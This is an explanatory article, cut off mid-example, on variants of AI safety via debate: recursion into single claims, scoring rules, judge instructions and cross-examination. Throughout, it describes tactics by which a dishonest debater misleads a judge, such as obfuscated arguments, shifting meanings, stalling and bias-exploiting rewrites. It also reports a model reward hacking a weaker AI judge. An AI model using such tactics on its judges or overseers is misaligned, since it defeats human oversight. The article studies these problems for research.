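# Variants of AI safety via debate: recursion into single claims, cross-examination, judge questions and debate without fixed structure

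## The debate game proposed in 2018 and the choices it left open

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue against each other in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that debater. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while they worked at OpenAI. Later researchers kept the debaters and the judge but changed much of the rest. Some narrowed the dispute to a single claim, some let the debaters or the judge ask questions, and some imposed hardly any structure.

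### Answers that nobody can check

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, this training teaches the model to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) define in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training although human judges have limited skill and time. Replacing the human raters with an AI model does not remove the difficulty. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*,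 trained a model against a weaker AI judge without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its mathematics got worse.

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are too hard for the person to perform but easy to recognise when done well. In still harder tasks, answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. An AI system could point out such a flaw, but the person may miss a flaw in that criticism, or in the criticism of the criticism. Debate continues this chain until it reaches something the person can judge. Irving had been looking for ways to break hard questions into easier ones, and told Quanta Magazine that debate "became a variant of that scheme".

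### The game, step by step

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

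Irving and colleagues suggest this instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." They propose training by self-play, in which one model plays both sides and learns from the verdicts. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go this way. Self-play also keeps the two sides equally strong, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not expose.

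This is a way of training a model. Once trained, the model can stop after step 2 and answer without a debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish it from another technique called debate, in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote to improve their answer. Most experiments on debate with a judge have skipped the training. Researchers prompt existing models to argue and count how often the judge picks the right answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe their own such measurements as a proxy, because the theory behind debate gives guarantees only for debaters that have converged in training.

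### The bet that lies are easier to refute than to defend

The debate game depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a dishonest debater (one defending a wrong answer) loses to an honest debater who exposes the lie, and training pushes the model towards honesty. More exactly, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own.

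"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Alaska, and the judge doesn't know whether a better destination exists. The opponent recommends Bali because it is warmer. The first debater replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the opponent answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can think of nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. They should not stop earlier just because the judge is confident, since the judge may have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

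This exchange leaves out much, such as the beaches and the weather in February. All the relevant points and counterpoints form a tree, with several possible replies branching off each statement, and the tree is far too large for a person to read. A debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, because each had reason to steer towards the branch where the other was weakest. Similarly, a novice at Go can learn which side played better from the final score of a game between two masters, without understanding the moves. The same logic requires strict rules, so a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

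The inference also needs a judge who responds to the better argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 68 AI-written dialogues about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the dialogues, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by padding them or adding jargon or fallacies. Each of 369 people judged one dialogue. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), and it could help either side, including the one accusing the innocent suspect. That should worry anyone who plans to use such verdicts as rewards. But the design favoured the manipulator, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge and left the opponent's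 speeches unchanged. The opponent couldn't answer the new fallacies, so refutation, which the bet relies on, had little chance to work.

### What a limited judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues support the bet with a result from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what is feasible. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Solving them may take exponentially long, because the computer can reuse its memory. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem.

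Suppose the judge is a polynomial-time procedure H. Alone, H can settle only questions answerable in polynomial time. If one debater supplies evidence x about a question q, H can settle questions whose answers it can check given the right evidence. With two debaters, the first wins if there exists a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge still sides with the first, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play by both debaters gives the right answer.

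Suppose, for example, that the dishonest debater claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The rules require it to split the range and give a count for each half, say four for 1 to 8 and three for 9 to 16. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false, and the honest debater points to the second. The dishonest debater then splits that range, claiming two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and the honest debater picks 9 to 12. Two more splits leave the claim that 9 is prime, which the judge can check. A debate about the primes up to 2ⁿ needs only n splits. The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the total claimed and tests one number for primality, whereas counting directly would mean going through all 2ⁿ numbers.

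The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for problems of this class, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. One debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to one alleged error, and the judge inspects only that part.

Both results rest on the large assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) observes that the honest debater in the 2018 game may have to simulate an exponential number of steps, and that the theory leaves open whether lying gives an advantage when both debaters have limited computing power. The paper presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest one with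 unlimited computing power, but these require an argument that humans could in principle check in full by careful analysis. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues still thought it unclear whether debate works when debaters have limited computing power. One obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can find. The theory also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues themselves called their complexity arguments "analogies only".

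### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue in text, so the first test used pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to guess a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, or from four in a second version. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. In the main version, each debater first committed to a digit, and the judge chose between the two. In a harder version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

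| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater's wins, liar uncommitted | Honest debater's wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Commitment made a large difference because a liar who must stick to one story gives the honest debater less to rebut. Moving second also helped. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest debater won 90.4% of games as second player and 87.4% as first. The experiment is weak evidence for debate in language. The debaters were search programs that tried thousands of continuations per move with full access to the judge, so no self-play training took place, and neither debater could lie about a pixel. The results do support the claim that evidence chosen half by an honest debater and half by a hostile one can inform a judge much better than evidence chosen at random.

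People at OpenAI also played a version in words. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued before a judge who could not see it. Each player could reveal one pixel. If the honest player pointed to the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, and then had to explain why there was no green above or below it. The honest player tended to win these informal games. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because detailed lies take effort to construct.

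### Hidden texts, weaker judges and the lone consultant

In both picture games, the debaters knew something the judge did not. This information asymmetry was a substitute for the situation debate is meant for, in which the debaters think better than the judge. Experiments in text used the same substitute, mostly with *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with 6,737 multiple-choice questions on stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On the harder half of the questions, most readers who had 45 seconds to search the text chose a wrong answer. People with unlimited time correctly answered 89.1% of a sample of these harder questions.

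Michael and colleagues turned the test into a debate by hiding the story from the judge. Human debaters who had read the story defended one right and one wrong answer, and could support their claims with short quotations that the software verified. A round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. Because the stories were fiction, the judges could rarely guess the answer beforehand.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. The judge talks to a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. The team intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model is persuasive and often dishonest. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, but the difference vanished when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat because the rules force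 half of the consultants to defend a falsehood. In their "open" version, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from giving the judge evidence from the text rather than from helping the judge check claims. The alternative to hiding the text is a capability asymmetry, where everyone has the same information but the debaters are more capable than the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments before human judges without expertise in them. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no gain. Results were mixed when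 weaker AI models were the judges. Capability asymmetry is closer to the problem debate has to solve, so success there should count for more than success with a hidden text.

### What a designer still has to decide

The five steps do not specify how far a debate should narrow. One line of argument suits a dispute that depends on a single fact, but many conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence combined. For those, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence in it. They also expected some judges to resist the rule that one refuted point can lose the debate. A person who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one may still believe the moving one.

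In the original game, debaters make statements and the judge stays silent until the verdict, so nobody has a right to ask questions. A designer may want to let the opponent ask questions, which could force a vague debater to make specific claims. The designer may also, or instead, want to let the judge ask questions, which could show both sides what the judge has failed to understand.

Another open choice was how much of the debate the judge reads. A person may lose track of a hundred statements even if each is easy to check. Irving and colleagues considered showing judges only three consecutive statements at a time, which is enough in theory, but they suspected that people would judge worse that way. In the recursive debates that Buhl and colleagues describe, the judge rules only on the last sub-problem.

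The judge could also learn, though it stayed fixed in the MNIST test. Irving and colleagues argued that training it together with the debaters would spoil the experiment, because such training requires already knowing the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. For real use, they proposed training a model to predict human verdicts, because human time is expensive. They also thought that people might become better judges with teaching or practice. A later agenda from New York University and Anthropic, on which the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) builds, relies on training the judge instead of imposing structure on the debate.

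Some debates will end with the truth still unclear. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance, provided it can defend the admission. In the holiday debate, one side might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and the other would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. If admitting ignorance wins too easily, debates settle nothing, and a developer would soon notice. The opposite error, in which a debater claims knowledge it lacks and its opponent cannot prove the lack, is harder to detect.

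## Narrowing a debate to one disputed claim

Debate can help a judge only if the honest debater can steer towards the flaw in the other side's argument. In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. In free conversation the honest debater often failed because the other side moved off the weak point before the judge could examine it. The team addressed this with recursion, in which the debaters pick one disputed claim from a round and spend the whole next round on it, repeating the process until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

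### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes work done in the second half of 2019 by a team that included Irving and Christiano, two of the three people who had proposed debate in 2018. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it before a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could use any trick. The team compared this to a layperson hiring a physicist. If the layperson pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist will give lazy and incorrect ones. If the team could find rules under which a human expert does best by being honest, developers could use similar rules to train AI systems.

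The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful understanding but little mathematics. In one problem, a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts, and the water level stays the same because the cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. The team also tried hiding a text from the judge, as the QuALITY debates later did, but preferred physics because the judge had to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts. The physics debates are therefore an early test of capability asymmetry.

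Good questions were hard to find because attentive judges had to get them wrong often, while the debaters had to be sure of the answer and know why it was right. A question about slinkies was unsuitable because, although videos show clearly how a slinky behaves, neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. The team dropped other questions when someone preparing the dishonest case noticed that the case was quite reasonable. The team wanted "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", so a failure of debate on these questions is more informative than a success would be.

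At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, with few other rules. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. These were the workers' accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support the right or the wrong answer. The second baseline was harder to beat. But the workers rushed, so the team brought in capable, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when these judges spent about an hour on one.

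Barnes and her colleagues then dropped the statistical comparison and aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. A small but significant gain over a baseline would not have satisfied them, because the theory predicts that honesty has a systematic advantage, and they thought such an advantage should be obvious to everyone taking part. The target is demanding, since judges in the later debates by Michael and colleagues were right only 84% of the time.

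### How dishonest debaters escaped

In free text, a dishonest debater could avoid committing to an answer by ignoring a question, calling it too vague or pretending to misunderstand it. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a question of its own. Barnes and colleagues interpreted this as an attempt to stall and take control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and in many debates the two debaters ended up repeating the most persuasive part of their case.

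A cleverer judge would not have solved this problem. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes described listening to two physicists who each say that the other has made a mistake. The physicists can tell which alleged mistake deserves attention, but a listener who knows no physics cannot, however closely they follow the argument. The structured rules are meant to use the debaters' knowledge of where the real mistake lies by letting them decide what the judge looks at.

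In a subtler trick, the dishonest debater broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made true claims that led, within that breakdown, to the wrong answer. It therefore had nothing false to retract. Debates went worse when the honest debater spent its time attacking this construction than when it built a case and the dishonest debater had to attack it. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had warned of a similar imbalance between attack and defence in policy debate, an American student competition. The team also worried that speaking first or last might give an advantage. For these reasons, it wanted both sides to move at the same time, and each to build its own case and attack the other's.

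### The structured round

The rules that emerged at the end of 2019 work as follows.

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write an argument of two to four supporting claims, without seeing what the other is writing. Each argument, including the position it supports, may run to 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can object to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together. A debater may raise any number of objections, but together they may not exceed 250 characters.
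3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. One challenged objection, together with the claim it attacks, becomes the subject of the next round. The debaters leave everything else behind.
5. The rounds go on until they reach a depth limit or until no challenged objection remains. The judge then decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

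The judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than alone. The judge sees the earlier rounds, but only as context for the last one. The text that decides the debate consists of two arguments and two sets of objections, which total at most 1,000 characters.

Barnes and colleagues had not decided who should choose the objection in step 4. In their tests they let the dishonest debater choose, which is the cautious option because if the honest debater still wins, it must be able to win on any objection still in dispute.

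Simultaneous moves are harder to arrange in training than between two people with assigned sides. Two copies of one model that choose their answers independently will often choose the same one, as abramdemski noted in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), a discussion on the Alignment Forum. Rohin Shah suggested discarding such cases and drawing new answers or a new question. abramdemski replied that agreement is a poor sign that the answer is right, and that training would then never correct errors the copies share. If the second debater answers after the first and must give a different answer, a judge who expects the first answer to be better may stop listening to the arguments. Assigning the sides of a yes-or-no question avoids both problems, but it excludes questions whose best answer is neither yes nor no.

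### Nine primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a dispute about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The honest debater correctly objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). A judge might be able to count the primes up to 10 but lose count before 20.

Each side supports its total by splitting the range at 10. The honest debater counts four primes in each half. The dishonest debater needs two counts that add up to nine, so it claims five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second count is correct, so the honest debater objects only to the first. The dishonest debater challenges the objection, because conceding would lower its total to eight.

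The next round covers only the claim that there are five primes up to 10 and the objection that there are four. If the debate reaches its depth limit here, the judge counts 2, 3, 5 and 7 and rules for the honest debater, who therefore also wins the argument about 20.

The dishonest debater could have put its error elsewhere. If it had claimed four primes in the lower half and five in the upper half, the honest debater would object to the upper-half count. If it had correctly claimed four in each half but still given a total of nine, the honest debater would object to the structure of the argument, because the addition is wrong. Any argument for nine contains a mistake, but the honest debater has to know where it is. If it objected to the claim that there are four primes from 11 to 20, it would spend the next round attacking a true statement and would lose, even though it was right about the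 total. Dishonest debaters later learned to exploit this with obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the error.

### Closing the loopholes

Debaters responded to the new rules with new tricks. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Barnes and Christiano list the problems their team had met by the end of 2020 and the rule it added to address each one. To counter ambiguous wording, one rule lets a debater question a saved earlier copy of its opponent. The other rules concern what the debaters argue about and how they are scored.

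Structured rounds did not solve the problem of the misleading framework. If every claim in a round is true and only the overall impression is false, an honest debater who must challenge a single claim has no false claim to attack. In the ice-cube puzzle, for instance, a debater might say truthfully that trapped air makes the cube float higher and that melting lets the air out, leaving the judge to conclude that the water level must change. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a standing question to every round: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round and explain why the true claims do not support the conclusion.

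A different problem arose because the debaters were arguing about whether claims were true. Philosophers dispute whether "the King of France is bald" is false or has no truth value, since France has no king, and a debater who is losing on substance can start that kind of dispute about almost any sentence. The later rules avoid the word "true" by having the judge decide which of two answers is better. Each debater answers a question, supports the answer with sub-questions and answers to them, and may offer a better answer to any of the opponent's sub-questions. Comparing answers suits a debater with partial knowledge, because "probably this, but possibly that" can beat a confident answer if the debater can show that the confidence is unjustified.

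But "better" is a looser standard than "true". Filan, an Australian citizen who lives in the United States, gave the example of someone asking whether he is Australian. "Yes" is correct, but unhelpful if the person wants to know where he lives. Which answer is better therefore depends on what the person asking needs, and Barnes accepted that it soon depends on ethics too. In policy debate, she said, some teams argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for them because of the good their victory would do. A debater could learn to make the same appeal during training. Barnes doubted that anyone should forbid it outright, since people will want to ask AI systems what they ought to do, and it's hard to answer that without appealing to the asker's values.

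Barnes and Christiano added a separate rule to discourage stalling. If a coin toss decided which debater chose the next subject, a dishonest debater could return to a question the debate had already covered whenever it won the toss, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could check. Barnes told Filan that a dishonest debater who can force draws is as worrying as one who can win, because a method that mostly produces draws is useless. Under the rule, each debater says at the end of a round whether it will give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses. If both will, random selection decides which of them chooses.

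This rule favours honesty. If a win is worth 1 point and each choice carries a penalty of 0.05, an honest debater who needs four choices to reach the opponent's error loses 0.2 points and then gains 1. A dishonest debater who faces a sound argument can keep making choices but will never reach an error that earns the lost points back. The penalty has to be small enough that an honest debater can make many choices and still come out ahead, and large enough that stalling loses a lot of points. The rule also assumes that the honest debater knows which choices lead to the error, as in the primes example.

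### Why winning more often is the wrong goal

Many honest answers are probabilities, and a simple contest between probabilities rewards exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim with a 98% chance of being correct. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. In 98 cases out of 100, the claim turns out to be correct and the judge prefers the dishonest debater because the higher figure looks better. A model that learns only from wins and losses will therefore learn to exaggerate.

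They replace the win with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. Under the logarithmic score, which is one such rule, a debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores zero, and worse forecasts score further below zero.

| Outcome | Chance | Honest debater (98%) | Dishonest debater (99.99%) |
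|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is correct | 98% | −0.0202 | −0.0001 |
| Claim is wrong | 2% | −3.9120 | −9.2103 |
| Expected score | | −0.0980 | −0.1843 |

The dishonest debater gains about 0.02 when the claim is correct and loses about 5.3 when it is wrong. With a 98% chance that the claim is correct and a 2% chance that it is wrong, the honest debater scores about 0.086 higher on average, so a model that maximises its expected score has no reason to exaggerate. This expected gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Barnes and Christiano describe it informally as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other.

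The whole correction comes from the rare claims that turn out to be wrong. In a run of 50 claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 36% chance that none is, and the exaggerating debater then outscores the honest one on all 50. Training would need a great many claims of this kind before the honest debater's advantage could be distinguished from chance. Somebody also has to establish what "actually happened", and on questions that people cannot check, the only available answer is the verdict of a further round. A judge who is wrong in more than a few per cent of such rounds would distort the scores badly, because nearly all of the honest debater's advantage depends on correctly identifying the 2% of claims that are wrong.

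Even well-calibrated probabilities can mislead if a debater gives them for each claim separately. Suppose the dishonest argument depends on two claims, A and B. The honest debater has good reason to think that exactly one of them is false but doesn't know which, so gives each a 50% chance of being true. A judge who treats the claims as independent would multiply these probabilities and conclude that the dishonest argument has a 25% chance of being sound, although the honest debater gives it no chance. To prevent this, both debaters must answer each sub-question assuming that its author answered the earlier ones correctly. The honest debater then gives A a 50% chance of being true, and B a 0% chance if A is true.

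### What the judge is told to assume

Under the 2019 rules, the judge is also told to assume that exactly one debater is trying to be as helpful as possible and to make only true claims, though this may be false. A debater therefore loses if the judge finds convincing evidence that it lied or misled, and the judge can accept whatever both sides agree on. Barnes and colleagues preferred this to asking which side has the stronger case overall. A person who does not understand the subject may still be able to spot a lie, but has little hope of weighing two long arguments about it.

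When one model plays both sides in training, both copies may lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that this does not affect the outcome once training has converged. If honesty wins more than half of its debates against every dishonest strategy, it is the best strategy, however the judge rules between two liars. They worry about the start of training, when perfectly honest play may be rare. If verdicts between two dishonest debaters are close to random, a model gains nothing by lying a little less and may never learn to be completely honest. A commenter on their post thought that models would still have some incentive to lie less, because the judge will tend to catch the more frequent liar first. The commenter added that this depends on how strictly judges punish lies on minor points, since a debater who is losing on a point will soon insist that it is irrelevant. In free-text debates, dishonest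 debaters had already proved good at changing the subject.

abramdemski raised a deeper difficulty, which concerns judges who vote for whichever answer they honestly find more likely. Take a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and two debaters who disagree about the sum of a long list. By the last round, the judge has verified one tiny sum, which on its own says almost nothing about the total. The judge's honest opinion of the total still comes down to which debater seems more trustworthy. A debater with a good reputation would therefore be wise to state its total and refuse to break it down, since each further claim only gives the opponent something to attack. Recursion would then never begin.

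Christiano answered with an instruction to the judge that depends on how many rounds are left. If none are left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. If rounds remain and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate one round shorter. A debater who gives reasons then beats one who gives none, and false reasons get challenged. Christiano conceded that the assumption fails early in training. Even late in training, an unchallenged statement may mean only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He called how much a judge may infer from the lack of a challenge "basically the open research question".

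abramdemski also asked why the debaters should know the length of the debate in advance, since they could save an indefensible claim for the last round, when nobody can attack it. In Christiano's view, a judge should give such a claim little credit unless it is self-evident, and with no rounds left "I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X". This keeps the last round honest, but it also means that a shallow debate can settle only what the judge could almost see without help.

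Conceded objections are even harder to interpret. When a debate stops early because nobody is challenging anything, under the 2019 rules the judge must assume that any conceded objection is probably valid. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this is wrong. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning. The dishonest debater raises an objection that would win only 15% of the time if debated, which is still better than its current 10%. If the honest debater challenges the objection, its chance of winning falls to 85%, but if it concedes, its chance falls only to 88%. So it concedes, and the judge must assume the objection is probably valid even though it would have failed 85% of the time if debated.

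Changing the instruction does not remove the problem, because the debaters will adapt. The meaning of a concession depends on when debaters choose to concede, which depends on how the judge will interpret it. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, formally study what rule an uninformed decision-maker should set for two better-informed advocates who each want only to win. In their model, the true state of the world limits the arguments each advocate can make. OpenAI's dishonest debaters could assert whatever they liked, so a rule that works in the model might still fail against them.

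### Little to read, much at stake

By August 2020 OpenAI's judges had five minutes to decide the final round. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for people to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters, on some of the harder *Thinking Physics* problems and a few puzzles in probability and statistics. Volunteers had to be very good at deception and believe that some dishonest strategy ought to win. Judges had to answer all five questions correctly in a test of attention and critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they would be careful people who did not know the subject. A separate person, who knew no more physics than the judges, settled what the wording of a question meant so that debates would not become arguments about definitions.

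These precautions make the later debates a fairer test than the early ones, but the published evidence is thin. Barnes and Christiano give no figures for how often the honest side won under any version of the rules, so nobody can say how close they came to 90%. Barnes played both sides in at least one debate. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for work that consisted largely of playing the game, seeing how people cheated and changing the rules. That is a good way to find loopholes, but it cannot show how much recursion improves a judge's accuracy. To measure that, the team would have had to run the same questions with and without recursion.

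Recursion reduces how much the judge has to read, but it also makes the outcome depend on one small claim. An honest debater with the right answer can lose the whole debate over a single clumsy supporting claim. Barnes and Christiano show how easily this happens with an honest argument they wrote out for a problem about three icebergs. The argument already contained more than 20 linked points, and only one branch had reached something that a judge could check directly. They note that the honest side would probably have lost at one of those points, because its author had not considered which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. The conclusion was correct, but the honest debater would have had to go back and rebuild that part of the argument.

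The judge's own mistakes also matter more in a recursive debate, because the outcome depends on a single claim. In a long discussion, a judge who misunderstands one point may still be right overall, because other points make up for it. A dishonest debater who knows what kind of claim the judge tends to get wrong can try to end a recursive debate on a claim of that kind.

The winning transcript may also fail to convince the judge. Barnes stressed to Filan that a single transcript supports the answer only on the assumption that both debaters played as well as possible and would have attacked any other weak claim. The judge of the primes debate has seen that there are four primes up to 10, but can conclude that there are eight up to 20 only if the debaters would have exposed an error in the other half. This is acceptable during training, where verdicts are used to shape the model's behaviour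 over many debates. A single transcript is much less useful to someone who needs to act on one particular answer and does not know how well training has gone.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how large an argument debate should be able to handle. In the Alignment Forum discussion, Vanessa Kosoy was sceptical that people can split every large argument into steps that a human can check. Kosoy still saw a use for AI systems whose answers a human can follow from start to finish, because they could find those answers much faster than people do. A judge in that kind of debate can hear the whole argument and vote honestly, and has less need of recursion. In the same discussion, abramdemski suggested dropping the assumption that large arguments split into checkable steps and defending a less ambitious thesis about debate. Christiano replied that he cared mostly about the ambitious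 thesis, which covers arguments too large for any judge to read. The NYU and Anthropic agenda is closer to Kosoy's position. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope of ending up where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct", and the agenda's judges assess a linear transcript, one continuous dialogue. Theorists have continued to work towards the more ambitious aim, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a new recursive protocol meant to handle obfuscated arguments.

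OpenAI's team later moved partly away from the all-or-nothing verdict. Christiano explained in the forum discussion that under the 2019 rules, a debate about X that depends on a disagreement about Y becomes a debate about Y, and the judge ignores X afterwards. In July 2020 he described revised rules under which the debaters return to X once they have settled Y. They can then make new arguments, and one of them may realize that it should concede. A debater who made an untenable claim about X is eventually penalized for it, in addition to whatever it won or lost in the debate about Y. This gives the honest debater a chance to recover from one badly chosen claim, but makes the debate longer.

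The judge loses context as the debate narrows, and returning to the original question does not fully restore it. A phrase that was clear within the full argument can have several reasonable meanings on its own, and a 250-character limit leaves debaters little room to say which one they intend. In OpenAI's debates, dishonest debaters soon noticed that they could change the meaning of "the iceberg" from one round to the next.

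## Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to stop dishonest debaters from changing what their claims mean between rounds. In cross-examination, a debater questions a saved earlier copy of its opponent. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot adapt its answers to the attack.

### A range that moves

The debate about primes shows the problem if it goes one round deeper. The dishonest debater defends the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It splits the range and claims three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The count of three is correct (2, 3 and 5), but the count of two is correct only if "between" includes 5 itself.

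| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in that range | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5, up to 10 | 7 | There is one prime, so the count of two is false |
| From 5 up to 10 | 5 and 7 | Both counts include 5, so they do not add up to five different primes |

The argument fails under either meaning, but in different places. If the honest debater objects that the range contains only one prime, the dishonest debater can say that the range includes 5. If the honest debater instead objects that the argument counts 5 twice, the dishonest debater can say that the range starts above 5. By then the next round has begun, and the debaters are no longer discussing the better objection.

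Barnes and colleagues describe the general pattern as a two-step argument for a conclusion Y: X is true, and X implies Y. X is ambiguous, and the meaning that makes it true is different from the one that would imply Y, which is false. They compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too. If there were only two possible meanings, the honest debater could ask which one applies. The serious cases involve concepts that take more text to define than the judge can read, so some ambiguity always remains for the dishonest debater to use.

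### The iceberg with and without its air

In an example from the physics debates, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. A dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg floats lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

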